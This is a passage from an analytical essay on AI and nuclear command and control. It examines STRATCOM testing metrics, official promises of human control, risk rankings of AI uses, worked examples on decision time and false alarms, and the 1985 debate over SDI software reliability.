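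Hart and Goldwater also raised a problem that gets less attention. The operators had dealt well with the false data, but there was an "air of confusion" afterwards, and the senators did not know whether the operators could have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of false data. Even after the repairs, GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events "have not stopped", and that the computers at NORAD and the other command posts still processed data differently.

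### How STRATCOM tests its command procedures

The second example concerns routine testing and comes from a single document. In October 2018 the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation that has long studied nuclear command, asked STRATCOM for papers on NC3 under the Freedom of Information Act. The papers STRATCOM released in November 2020 included the June 2020 edition of Strategic Instruction 526-01. STRATCOM blacked out parts of it, applying the compilation rule to some unclassified passages that it said would reveal classified relationships if read together. Hayes, the institute's director, published his analysis in March 2026.

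The instruction tells the armed services how to test nuclear weapon systems and report the results. Planners use these results to estimate "damage expectancy", the chance that a weapon will do the desired damage to its target. They multiply the probability of damage on arrival by the probability of arrival, which has four factors:

*Probability of arrival = survival before launch × weapon reliability × penetration of defences × (1 − chance of clipping terrain)*

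A separate figure, "command and control procedures reliability", is the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. This time is measured from when the message is sent to when the weapon is released, and includes decoding and authentication. Where feasible, a test flight should begin with an exercise order so that it tests the whole sequence. If that isn't practical, the services may test the stages separately. Each service chooses its own statistical method, subject to STRATCOM's approval.

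Hayes's main finding is that the formula does not include this second figure, which STRATCOM uses to spot deficiencies and trends. He illustrates the difference with invented numbers. If a missile works 90 percent of the time, and its crew receives and carries out a valid order 85 percent of the time, the chance of both is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent, but a planner who looks only at the missile would put it at 90 percent.

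The released text supports that finding, but it doesn't fully support Hayes's conclusion that such metrics may give commanders, and especially the president, an "illusion of control" and make them readier to use nuclear weapons. The instruction shows how the services report numbers, but not which numbers a president sees or believes. The formula can also be read more innocently, as an estimate of how much damage a weapon will do once the order has got through. Planners who have both figures can multiply them, even if the instruction doesn't tell them to.

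A 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, gives Hayes a better argument. Carter thought that no single probability could describe communications in a nuclear war, because links would fail, recover and fail again as the attack went on. Peacetime tests can't reproduce this, so a high score in them might mislead even someone with full classified access.

The instruction does not address how likely a president is to give an order because of a false warning. Its reliability figure applies only once a valid order has been given, so it concerns the "always" half of the always/never requirement. The instruction also has no measures designed for AI. Hayes suggests adding false positive and false negative rates, resistance to deceptive inputs, and the time that people and software need to work together. He acknowledges that STRATCOM may have revised the instruction since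 2020.

Outsiders now know what STRATCOM measures, but not the results. The released pages give the rating thresholds for one radio link between aircraft and missile launch sites: 99 percent connectivity is rated green, and anything below 96 percent is rated red. The reliability of crews and procedures remains secret, as do the required number of tests, the statistical confidence levels, and the amount of decline that would count as a problem. An outsider can argue that the method leaves something out, but can't determine how much the omission matters without the secret numbers.

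### Other nuclear-armed states

The widest comparison of nuclear command systems comes from a workshop of fifty experts that Nautilus and two partners organised at Stanford in January 2019. The workshop report, *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), lists fifteen systems worth studying: those of the nine nuclear-armed states, five NATO countries with a role in delivering American weapons, and South Africa, which gave up its arsenal. The workshop covered ten of them. The report describes outsiders' claims about such secretive systems as "necessarily modest", and the known near misses as probably only a fraction of the real number. The workshop's rules also prohibited revealing who said what, so readers often cannot tell whether a statement came from a former commander or an academic.

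The table gives some of what they report, as of 2019.

| State | What the workshop could describe | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Algorithms interpret early-warning data, and the human monitor seldom needs to correct them | How the software copes with natural phenomena nobody has programmed into it |
| China | The Central Military Commission alone directs the nuclear forces | How much automation its leaders want, and whether tight control matters more to them than surviving an attack |
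| Britain | The prime minister decides, and leaves a sealed letter for each missile submarine's commander | The contents of the letters and the full procedure for opening them |
| France | A 2008 law lets officials classify any information relevant to making or handling nuclear weapons | How orders reach the submarines, and what options the president has |
| India | A council under the prime minister authorises use | The "alternate chains of command" that a 2003 official statement mentions |
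| Pakistan | Civilians are formally in charge, but the army has real control | Who could fire a weapon once it was in the field |
| Israel | The prime minister and civilian associates keep nuclear matters apart from the military | Whether this separation extends to the submarines |
| North Korea | It has no long-range early warning | Who would decide if Kim Jong Un could not |

Some entries are better supported than others. India's council appears in an official statement that anyone can check. The claim about Russia's human monitors would matter greatly to a study of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, but Hayes and colleagues name no source for it. One of the clearest descriptions is of South Africa's system, which no longer exists. No single government body there could assemble a complete weapon, and each level of authority had its own codes.

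Differences in openness between nuclear states skew the literature. The United States has a freedom of information law, and its auditors and committees publish their findings, so American failures dominate. Other states may have had similar failures and kept them quiet, so the literature is weak evidence that American computers are unusually accident-prone. Petrov's false alarm of 1983, for example, became known only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

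Researchers know about the Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", mainly from interviews. In the 1990s and 2000s, former Soviet officers and designers, among them Valery Yarynich, described it to Western researchers and journalists, including Bruce Blair and David Hoffman. It was designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the leadership. In outline, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. If the system then lost contact with the high command and sensors detected nuclear explosions, special rockets could take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

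The interviews agree well enough to establish that Perimeter existed and roughly what it was for. They are much less reliable on whether a machine could have completed the launch sequence alone, which is the point that matters most for debates about automation. Yarynich insisted that a small crew in a bunker had to make the final decision, while popular accounts often describe a fully automatic doomsday machine. Yarynich's account is more credible because he had worked on Soviet command systems, but outsiders have no Soviet equivalent of the Hart and Goldwater report to check it against. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter was still on duty, but he didn't explain how it worked at that point. In 2019 Hayes and colleagues could not say whether China wanted something similar.

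## How risks can be analysed without secret figures

People outside government can't look up how often US warning software fails or how many minutes a president would have in a real attack. They can still read official promises closely to work out what they permit. Where a number is missing, they can try several values and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, they don't need the secret value for that question, and if it changes, they know which figure to ask for.

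### What promises of human control allow

Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) collects the main official promises of human control and tests them against a hypothetical case. Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford, describes a command chain in which no person appears until the last step. Software takes in data from satellites and radars, classifies what it finds as an attack or something harmless, and sends the leader a single recommendation, marked high confidence, to accept or reject. Lin thinks this technically keeps a human in the loop but is hardly reassuring, because the leader can judge the recommendation only by the system that produced it.

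The promises sound alike, but read literally they treat this case differently.

| Promise | What stays in human hands | Does it allow Lin's chain? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Only if assessing a warning does not count as "informing" |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | "Human political control" of the weapons | Yes |
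| Joint paper by France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Only if assessing a warning does not count as "informing" |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |

Lin's verdict therefore looks right for the British promise and for the statement by Biden and Xi. The American wording is harder to reconcile with his chain, because in that chain the software informs the president with nobody else involved. But Lin also says it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early warning. A government could clarify this in one public sentence without revealing anything about its sensors.

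The ambiguity could matter in practice. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that he favoured a human "on the loop" over a human "in the loop" for detecting nuclear missiles, because machines are faster (Hruby and Miller, 2021, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*). A person in the loop makes the final decision, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. The 2022 promise rules out O'Shaughnessy's proposal if it covers missile detection, but if it covers only later steps, the military could adopt the proposal and still keep the promise.

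The joint paper of 2022 doesn't mention AI, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He adds that the US State Department had a similar clause in its draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI, but left it out of the published text. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, explain that it was left out because officials from states without nuclear weapons objected that a promise of human control might lend legitimacy to humans deciding to use those weapons. That objection has little to do with machines, and a better definition of "control" would not answer it.

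Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI in nuclear command when Su and colleagues wrote. However, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". This is a judgement about current technology, so it could change as the technology does.

Outsiders can also draft a stricter definition of human control. States debating autonomous conventional weapons have listed what a human operator needs, including enough information about the system and the situation, room to exercise judgement, and the ability to change the task or switch the system off. Su and colleagues take this list from a 2024 United Nations report. For nuclear warning, "enough information" could mean that the leader or an adviser sees evidence that has not passed through the software, a test Lin's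 chain would fail. Nuclear-armed states may not want such a precise definition, though. In the debate on conventional weapons, Russia rejects any notion of "meaningful" control, and the United States prefers to speak of human judgement.

Even a strict rule about who decides wouldn't ensure that those people exercise their own judgement. Early in the Iraq War, in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say on firing, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), but Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". A close reading of a promise can show that it permits a bad arrangement, but not whether the people in a permitted arrangement would use their authority.

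### Sorting uses by risk

Lin also offers six criteria for telling safer uses of AI from more dangerous ones. Three of them (low stakes, time for human review and a clear way to measure success) resemble the rule that participants in the 2025 workshop arrived at. The other three are that companies should already be doing something similar, the rest of the system should keep working if the AI fails, and an independent mechanism should limit the worst outcome. The table roughly applies his criteria to three uses.

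| Lin's criterion | Predicting which part will fail | Planning flight routes in peacetime | Merging sensor data during an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Mostly | Mostly, if planners catch them | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Yes | In part |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Minutes at most |
| Testers can check the output against the truth | Yes | In part | For ordinary launches, but not for a nuclear attack |
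| The rest of the system works without the AI | Probably | Probably | Depends on the installation |
| Something independent limits the worst outcome | Yes, ordinary inspection | Yes, human review | Depends on the installation |

An outsider can fill in most of this table. The exceptions are two cells in the last column, which depend on how engineers connected the software to everything else. Those cells matter a great deal, because the merging software is far less dangerous if operators can switch it off and read the radars directly.

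Lin says that his criteria share no common measure, so he suggests counting how many of them a proposal meets. The count is useful for comparing proposals, but a high count isn't enough reason to approve one. In his example, an AI that could launch intercontinental missiles would be less risky if someone could disable a missile launched by accident. The AI would then meet one more criterion, but Lin does not suggest that anyone should build it. It seems more sensible to consider the stakes of each proposal first, then use the other criteria to choose among those whose stakes are acceptable.

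The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sorts the possible uses of AI by function instead. It reports on a second meeting, held in February 2026, where more than 60 people divided these uses into eight groups: weapons research, situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. They saw less risk in research and possibly extreme risk in decision support. In a paper for the meeting, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who used to work for the Joint Staff, examines the five standard command functions and finds the least risk in force management, which includes logistics and upkeep.

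These rankings agree on the least and most risky uses, since hardly anyone objects to software that predicts faulty parts or wants software to order a launch. They conflict on the uses in between, most clearly on decision support. Hruby and Miller called it relatively low risk and probably stabilising in 2021, but five years later the FAS participants called its risk potentially extreme.

Long's paper suggests why two people can rank the risk of "decision support" differently while agreeing about every tool the term covers. A US president already has a decision aid, a binder of options known as the Black Book. Someone could put the same pages on a tablet, then add three-dimensional displays, then links to databases. A later version might predict what information the president was looking for, and the next might recommend a course of action with arguments for and against. All of these count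 as decision support, but Long thinks each step probably adds risk. Hruby and Miller wrote before chatbots that give advice became common, and may well have had the earlier steps in mind.

Analysts also disagree about planning. The 2025 workshop placed it among the riskier uses, while Long puts it towards the safer end. He notes that the US agency that analyses satellite images already uses machine learning for the first pass, and that military targeting relies on those images. Lin's criterion about time resolves much of this disagreement. Planners who choose targets in peacetime have weeks to check the software's work, but an officer who receives a new strike option during a crisis does not. Long himself warns that generating options quickly could cause trouble for whoever has to choose among them.

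The disagreement over early warning is harder to resolve. The 2025 participants called early warning low-stakes, but those at the 2026 meeting thought that using AI to merge warning data might raise the risk of an accidental error. Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of the present semi-automated system, but none of these sources gives a figure.

All these schemes start from a list of nuclear command functions, so they miss dangers that begin elsewhere. Shanahan worries about one such danger, AI in conventional systems, which is worse because leaders may not know that AI was involved. Lin gives an example with no AI in nuclear command, in which one side lets software attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the other side's nuclear forces, its leaders may think a nuclear attack is coming. FAS recommends that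 analysts specify the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. That is good advice, though in Lin's example analysts would also have to specify what the adversary can see.

### Where the minutes go

The comparison that FAS originally said could happen outside classification was between ways of giving a president more time. It starts from a subtraction:

*Decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − conferring − transmission and launch*

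"Conferring" here means getting the leader and advisers onto one secure call and briefing them. Transmission and launch come last, but they still reduce the time the leader has to decide, because missiles have to leave the ground before the attack arrives.

The times in this example are invented. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detection takes 2, assessment 4, conferring 6, and transmission and launch 8. That leaves the leader 10 minutes to decide. The table shows how various changes would affect that time, and repeats the calculation for a missile fired from a nearby submarine that arrives in 12 minutes.

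| Change | Decision time, 30-minute flight | Decision time, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | None (8 minutes short) |
| AI halves assessment | 12 minutes | None (6 minutes short) |
| AI makes assessment instant | 14 minutes | None (4 minutes short) |
| Better conferencing halves conferring | 13 minutes | None (5 minutes short) |
| Better links cut transmission and launch by a quarter | 12 minutes | None (6 minutes short) |
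| Halved assessment, better conferencing and better links together | 17 minutes | None (1 minute short) |
| No reliance on launching before impact | No deadline set by the missile | No deadline set by the missile |

With these inputs, better conferencing saves more time than AI that halves the assessment, but this depends on how long each step takes. If assessment took 8 minutes and conferring 2, the total would be the same, but halving assessment would save 4 minutes and halving conferring only 1. An outsider who doesn't know the actual times therefore can't say which of the two the Pentagon should buy first.

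Other results hold whatever numbers are used. AI that speeds up assessment can't save more time than assessment takes, and probably saves less, because some of that time is spent waiting. NORAD's analysts check a satellite's alert against ground-based radar, as Hruby and Miller describe. A ground radar can't see a missile until it rises above the horizon, and faster software doesn't make that happen sooner. Software could save the waiting time only by skipping the radar check, which would remove the second source of evidence.

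AI also helps least where time is shortest. In the 12-minute case, even the three improvements together leave no time to decide. The time can be even shorter in South Asia. Su and colleagues report that, according to an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, the country had 30 to 45 seconds during the May 2025 conflict to assess whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. They see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to add AI. But faster computing would address only part of the problem, because tracking a missile does not reveal what it carries.

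Missile flight time doesn't matter in the last row of the table, unlike in the others, because a state that doesn't rely on launching under attack has no need to fire before the incoming missiles land. Shanahan says leaders may have mere minutes if they plan to launch on warning, and days or weeks in other scenarios. The state would face new deadlines, such as how long the surviving commanders could stay in contact with the forces. Still, AI assessment wouldn't give leaders more time than this change of posture under any plausible set of timings.

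US officials usually call the posture "launch under attack", which suggests that bombs have already gone off. Su and colleagues call the term misleading because the missiles would be launched before the first detonation, based on warnings from several independent sensors.

Whether a state can safely give up the option of launching before an attack lands depends on how many of its weapons would survive. Suppose a country has 100 weapons in silos and five submarines at sea with 20 each, and its leaders believe that 50 surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Assume, as a worst case, that an attack destroys every silo. If the enemy also sinks one submarine, 80 weapons remain, and if it sinks two, 60 remain, so the country can still wait. If it sinks three, only 40 remain, and the policy of waiting fails.

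The communication links matter as well as the submarines. With two submarines lost, 60 weapons survive. But if each remaining submarine has only an 80 percent chance of receiving its orders, the expected number of weapons available falls to 48, just below the requirement. Better communications would then help this country more than faster warning software, even if they saved no time.

Open analysis can find these thresholds, but it can't show which side of them a real country is on. Navies keep their estimates of submarine detection secret, and AI makes those estimates less certain. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that cited AI among the developments threatening American missile submarines and argued for mobile land-based missiles on that basis. Horowitz and colleagues are more cautious about the threat, because an attacker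 trying to disarm an enemy has to find the launchers and track them until the weapons arrive. They expect states that doubt the survival of their forces to accept riskier kinds of automation, so the states with the most to gain from extra time may be the least able to get it by changing posture.

There is also a strategic argument for keeping the option. An attacker who knows that silo missiles will stay in their silos has a better chance of destroying them, and may be more tempted to try. One response is to remove these missiles, which Lin says would obviously reduce the danger from a mistaken warning. He leaves open whether the United States should do it. The subtraction above can't settle that question because it measures only time, not deterrence.

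The comparison so far assumes that leaders gain whatever time AI saves, which Su and colleagues mention as a potential benefit. But leaders may not gain that time, as some participants in the 2025 workshop feared. If AI saves 2 minutes of assessment but leads the president to decide 3 minutes sooner, the president has 1 minute less to deliberate. At the 2026 meeting, one panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis, because contacts between human officials move slowly and leave room for restraint. FAS therefore suggests avoiding systems whose design automatically shortens deliberation.

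Shanahan goes further and judges that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He may be right, but the arithmetic doesn't prove it, because automation could also free an officer from clerical work and leave more time to think. Horowitz and colleagues accept that automation may either give people more time in a crisis or remove the slack that lets them notice a mistake and step in. Designers can influence which happens, for example by having the software show how many minutes remain before anyone needs to decide. The effect on a real president is hard to predict, and few experiments could come close to measuring it.

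### What an alarm is worth

The usefulness of extra minutes depends on how much a leader should believe the alarm. Real attacks are so rare that even an alarm from a very good warning system often deserves less belief than people expect.

Take a "warning event" to be anything that sensors pick up and operators have to evaluate, such as a space launch. Suppose that one such event in 100,000 is an attack, that the system raises an alarm for 99 percent of attacks, and that it also raises one for every 1,000th harmless event. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an alarm means an attack:

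*(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent*

Ten million events would include 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, the share of alarms caused by real attacks would rise to about 9 percent. Adding a second sensor with the same error rates as the current one would help far more, provided the two fail independently. Both would then be wrong about only one harmless event in a million. Over ten million events, real attacks would set off both sensors 98 times and harmless events would do so 10 times, so about 91 percent of double alarms would come from real attacks.

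Suppose the two sensors share AI software, as in the earlier example, and the software makes both wrong at once in one event out of 10,000. This adds about 1,000 false double alarms to the previous 10, and the chance that a double alarm means an attack drops back to about 9 percent. The table repeats these calculations for other assumptions about how often an event is an attack.

| Share of events that are attacks | One sensor | One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | Two independent sensors agree | Two sensors agree but share a 1 in 10,000 failure |
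|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 49% | 1% |

The percentages vary widely from row to row, so none of them can be taken as the real probability. But in every row, two sensors with the shared failure do no better than a single improved sensor. Making the individual sensors more accurate doesn't help either. If each had a tenth of the false alarms, the last column of the middle row would still be about 9 percent, because the shared failure would cause almost all the double alarms that remained. This holds whatever the secret error rates are, as long as the shared failure is much more common than two independent failures at once.

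The public record offers a rough check on the invented inputs. The routine conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted for 1979 and early 1980 average about 2,500 a year. If each was a warning event, one false alarm per 1,000 events would mean two or three a year, which matches the guess by NORAD's spokesmen about false data. The match is partly luck, since a faulty chip can send false data when the sensors have picked up nothing. The attack rate of one per 100,000 events looks less realistic. It would mean an attack about every forty years, which is probably too often for quiet times and much too rarely for a severe crisis.

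Stanislav Petrov's case shows how much that assumption matters. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the Soviet system reported a missile strike with the "highest" confidence, and Petrov later said he had put the odds at 50/50. In the table, a warning from one sensor justifies those odds only if one event in 1,000 is an attack. That rate may not have been absurd in the tense autumn of 1983. "Confidence" can also mean two things. A system may report 99 percent confidence that its data look like a launch when the chance of a real attack is 1 percent. The recommendation in Lin's imaginary chain would be especially dangerous if the leader mistook one figure for the other.

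These calculations show that Long could be right that AI would cause few false alarms in early warning, and that the FAS participants could still be right to worry about merging the data. In the example, the shared software removes most of the benefit of having two sensors, even though it fails only a tenth as often as either one. Comparing error rates alone would make it look like an improvement. It is therefore more important to ask people with classified access how often the AI makes both channels fail together than how often it fails.

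Testing might not answer that question, even for an official with every clearance. For a double alarm in the middle row to be more likely real than false, the shared failure would have to occur in slightly fewer than one in 100,000 events. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 300,000 events in a row without such a failure, which would take around 120 years at the rate of 1979 and 1980. Simulations are faster, but they contain only the failures that somebody thought to include. Hruby and Miller note that there is, fortunately, little real data on early-warning failures, and that engineers would have to construct simulated data carefully.

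In November 1979, test data entered NORAD's live computers and caused a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI that had to judge from all the early-warning data whether an attack was under way would almost certainly have classified it as real. A realistic exercise tape imitates the whole pattern of a real attack, so someone could tell the warning was false only by looking beyond the sensor data. In the model's terms, the tape was a shared failure, and more data of the same kind would only have made the software's wrong assessment more confident.

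Lin may be too pessimistic about that incident, since the satellites had detected nothing. An AI that read only the contaminated computer would have been fooled, but one with a direct satellite feed would have received conflicting evidence. What it did next would depend on its design. His argument is strongest as a warning about where engineers connect the software, because even a very capable AI can't detect a failure if it is placed after the point where the failure occurs.

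Information from outside the sensors could help, and Long suggests adding intelligence about the readiness of an adversary's forces. In Bayes' rule, this changes the starting estimate of how likely an attack is. It also creates a risk of counting the same information twice. Suppose that the software raises the starting estimate a hundredfold because of a crisis and reports a 50 percent chance of attack. A president who doesn't know this may make the same adjustment for the crisis again and arrive at 99 percent. To avoid this, the software would have to show its starting estimate separately from the sensor evidence.

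The model leaves out a good deal. It treats an alarm as a yes or a no, whereas operators see how many missiles there are, where they came from and whether the displays agree. In June 1980, erratic changes in the number of missiles displayed helped expose the fault. The model also treats false alarms as accidents that happen at a steady rate. Hruby and Miller point out that a third party might fake signals of an attack as a diversion, and it would presumably do so when people were likely to believe them.

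Missed attacks barely affect these percentages. If the improved single sensor caught only 90 percent of attacks instead of 99, the middle row would fall from about 9 percent to 8. Leaders who fear a disarming strike would care about the extra missed attacks much more than this small difference suggests, and might accept more false alarms to avoid them. Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing an attack may push states towards wider and faster use of AI.

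A leader also can't decide what to do from a probability alone. If the chance that an attack is under way is 91 percent, launching in response carries a 9 percent chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. A president whose forces can survive an attack can wait to see whether anything lands, but one who has to launch the missiles before then must decide based on the 91 percent estimate.

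## The 1985 public dispute over missile defence software

In 1985, forty years before the FAS workshop, computer scientists argued in public over whether anyone could trust the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned defence against nuclear missiles nicknamed "Star Wars". President Reagan had proposed it in March 1983, when he asked scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, would detect Soviet missiles, tell warheads from decoys, shoot, check what they had hit and shoot again within about half an hour. Only computers could coordinate this, so the Pentagon office in charge of SDI asked nine scientists to advise it on the "battle management" software.

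One of them, David Parnas of the University of Victoria in Canada, attended the first meeting and resigned on 28 June. Mohr (1985) first reported the resignation two weeks later in the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. Two journals then printed the eight short essays Parnas had sent with his resignation letter, under the title *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

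Parnas had secret clearances, advised the Navy and had worked on software for one of its attack aircraft, so he was not really an outsider. The dispute is still a good test of open study because people without clearance could read his reasons and check them.

### Parnas's argument

Parnas first explains why software surprises the people who write it. An engineer who knows that a beam holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes can assume that it holds fifteen, because small changes in load have small effects. Software lacks this continuity, so a program that works in two similar cases may fail in a third between them. Computer hardware has the same problem in principle, but engineers build it from many copies of small circuits that they can test completely. A large program has far too many different states to test completely, so programmers release it once they are finding new bugs slowly enough,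 and fix the rest as users run into them.

Parnas thought that SDI ruled out this trial and error. Programmers writing software that aims weapons have to make assumptions about how enemy missiles and decoys look and move, and the enemy could change both on the day of the battle. The programmers also could not know which of their own computers and links would survive. Some software does cope with damage, but Parnas had seen it succeed only under conditions that would all be absent in a missile battle: failures were rare, independent and familiar from experience, the system had capacity to spare, and a late answer did no lasting harm.

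Testing would not make up for the missing knowledge. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires ground tests and then flight tests, and bugs still turn up in combat, where programmers repair them on the spot. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. SDI's software would get its first realistic test in a nuclear war, which would end before anyone could fix the bugs.

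Some computer scientists hoped to prove mathematically that a program was correct. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and the official estimate for SDI was in the millions. His more basic objection was that a proof shows that a program matches its specification, the written statement of what it should do, and nobody knew enough to write a reliable specification for this battle.

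Parnas did not expect AI to help either. In 1985, AI often meant programs built from experts' rules of thumb, which he found inconsistent and incomplete. Developers added a new rule whenever the program got a case wrong, and ended up with a program whose behaviour nobody could predict. He also doubted there were any experts to copy, since he knew of nobody who could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

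He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". On this view, the software might have worked, but the country would have had no good reason to rely on it.

Parnas says his conclusions rest on more than 20 years of research on software, including more than eight on programs for military aircraft, and on features specific to SDI. He derives those features from Reagan's stated goal, the short flight of a missile and the fact that an enemy adapts, none of which required classified information. His experience is harder for a reader to check. He relies on it when he writes that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources and that he did not expect 20 more years of research to change this, so these claims are an expert's forecast rather than a deduction. His best evidence for the forecast was a Navy project, begun in 1977, in which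 he set out to rebuild a single real-time program using the best methods available. It should have taken two to four years but was still going in 1985.

### Could the critics know what SDI required?

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought the critics had claimed far more than they could know. His replies survive as drafts in his computer files at Stanford. In *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he pointed out that the software would depend on which sensors and weapons the Pentagon chose. Since the sensors and weapons were still at the research stage, the software requirements were "completely unknown", and an estimate of ten million instructions was as good or bad as any other. He argued that no principle of computer science limits how large a reliable program can be. He thought programmers could test the software in simulations harsher than a real attack and prove parts of it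 correct. He also thought they had time to improve both methods while engineers developed the hardware. He accused the critics of speaking "beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI.

McCarthy is right that nobody had shown the software to be impossible. But his main point applies to both sides, because anyone who doesn't know the requirements can't promise to meet them either. He also conflates two kinds of ignorance. In 1985 nobody knew what the American system would look like, but time or a security clearance could fix that. Nobody knew how the Soviet Union would attack the system either, and Parnas's argument depends mostly on this second kind of ignorance. American design documents wouldn't contain the answer. Spies might have learned about Soviet decoys, but the Soviet Union could have changed them afterwards.

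McCarthy's best example was the telephone network. He wrote that when AT&T switched to electronic exchanges, its program was about as long as the one planned for SDI and had never been tested end to end, yet it worked when the company turned it on. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990), an Air Force captain's master's thesis, describes how people at AT&T's own laboratories disagreed about the comparison. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at Bell Labs, held that the telephone network already had most of the attributes essential to SDI's software. Designers and maintainers at the same laboratories told Congress that new equipment rarely works reliably when it first joins the network, even after rigorous testing. The network could survive this because a failed call does little harm and engineers can try again.

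In a later draft, *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he proposed a fairer test, a survey of how many failures, delays and cost overruns in past military and space projects had come from software. Based on newspaper reports, he believed that hardware caused nearly all of them, which would leave plenty of money and time for improving the software. The survey was a good idea, and anyone could have done much of it from public records. But its results would have been weaker evidence about SDI, because software on a space mission doesn't face an opponent trying to confuse it.

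### Decentralised designs

The strongest technical reply came from the panel that Parnas had left, which became known as the Eastport Study Group. In an unclassified report in December 1985, the group said the Pentagon should develop the software and the overall architecture together. According to Adams, it recommended a design in which local battle managers would each control a few sensors and weapons and report to regional managers, which would report to a global one. No part would need instructions from above every millisecond, so programmers could write and test simpler pieces, and damage to one group would not stop the others.

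This would waste some shots, since two weapons might fire at the same missile. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a conservative think tank's defence of the programme, cites Eastport's preliminary estimate that uncoordinated weapons would match a perfectly coordinated system if there were 20 percent more of them. By then the Pentagon was studying Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer. Private estimates put its software at 700,000 lines, while estimates for SDI as a whole had gone as high as 100 million. Objections based on program length therefore depended heavily on which design the critic had in mind.

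But decentralisation does much less against a mistake that every unit shares, as with the paired warning sensors in earlier examples. Suppose each of 1,000 interceptors has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the rest. About 900 will work, and almost certainly more than 850. Now suppose instead that they all run the same program, which has a 10 percent chance of mistaking the enemy's new decoys for warheads. The average is still 900, but one time in ten the whole defence fails. Having different teams write programs for different interceptors would help, unless the teams all made the same wrong assumption about the decoys.

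Borning (1987), drawing on a later paper by Parnas, argued in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that a battle station working alone must perform all the functions of the full system, so its software would not be much simpler. The stations would also still affect one another, because they would need to share data to track missiles and pick out decoys, and debris or noise from one station's hit could blind another's sensors. This is a fair objection to a system of large stations, but a weaker one to interceptors that each do one simple job.

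### What the official reports added

Commander James Offutt, the SDI's deputy director for battle management, conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough, and said the panel's job was to look for new ones. He was convinced that computer simulation would allow realistic tests. The Pentagon later planned a National Test Bed, a network of laboratories and test sites with its hub in Colorado, so that engineers could simulate attacks from beginning to end.

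The Heritage Foundation's report supports this with the good point that a program cannot distinguish the inputs of a real attack from those of a machine imitating one. That holds only if the imitation is accurate, and engineers would have had to guess at the Soviet part. Heritage also cites a 1986 experiment in which about a million lines of code, written in six months, guided one rocket into another and worked the first time. If the account is right, the experiment disproves the maxim "no program works the first time", which Mohr had heard from Herbert Lin, whose criteria for AI appear in the previous section. But the test had a single target, whose behaviour the engineers could study in advance.

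Some official reviewers did not share the programme's optimism. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, a study for the SDI office, found gaps between the testing the system needed and the technology likely to be available. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1987), which advises the Pentagon, called setting the requirements the hardest and most crucial part of building software. It recommended giving users an early prototype so that they could discover what they wanted, but nobody could try one out in a nuclear war. Yet the chairman, Frederick Brooks, had told senators that he saw no reason engineers could not build the SDI software with existing methods. When the SDI office briefed his task force, it had no software plan to show them.

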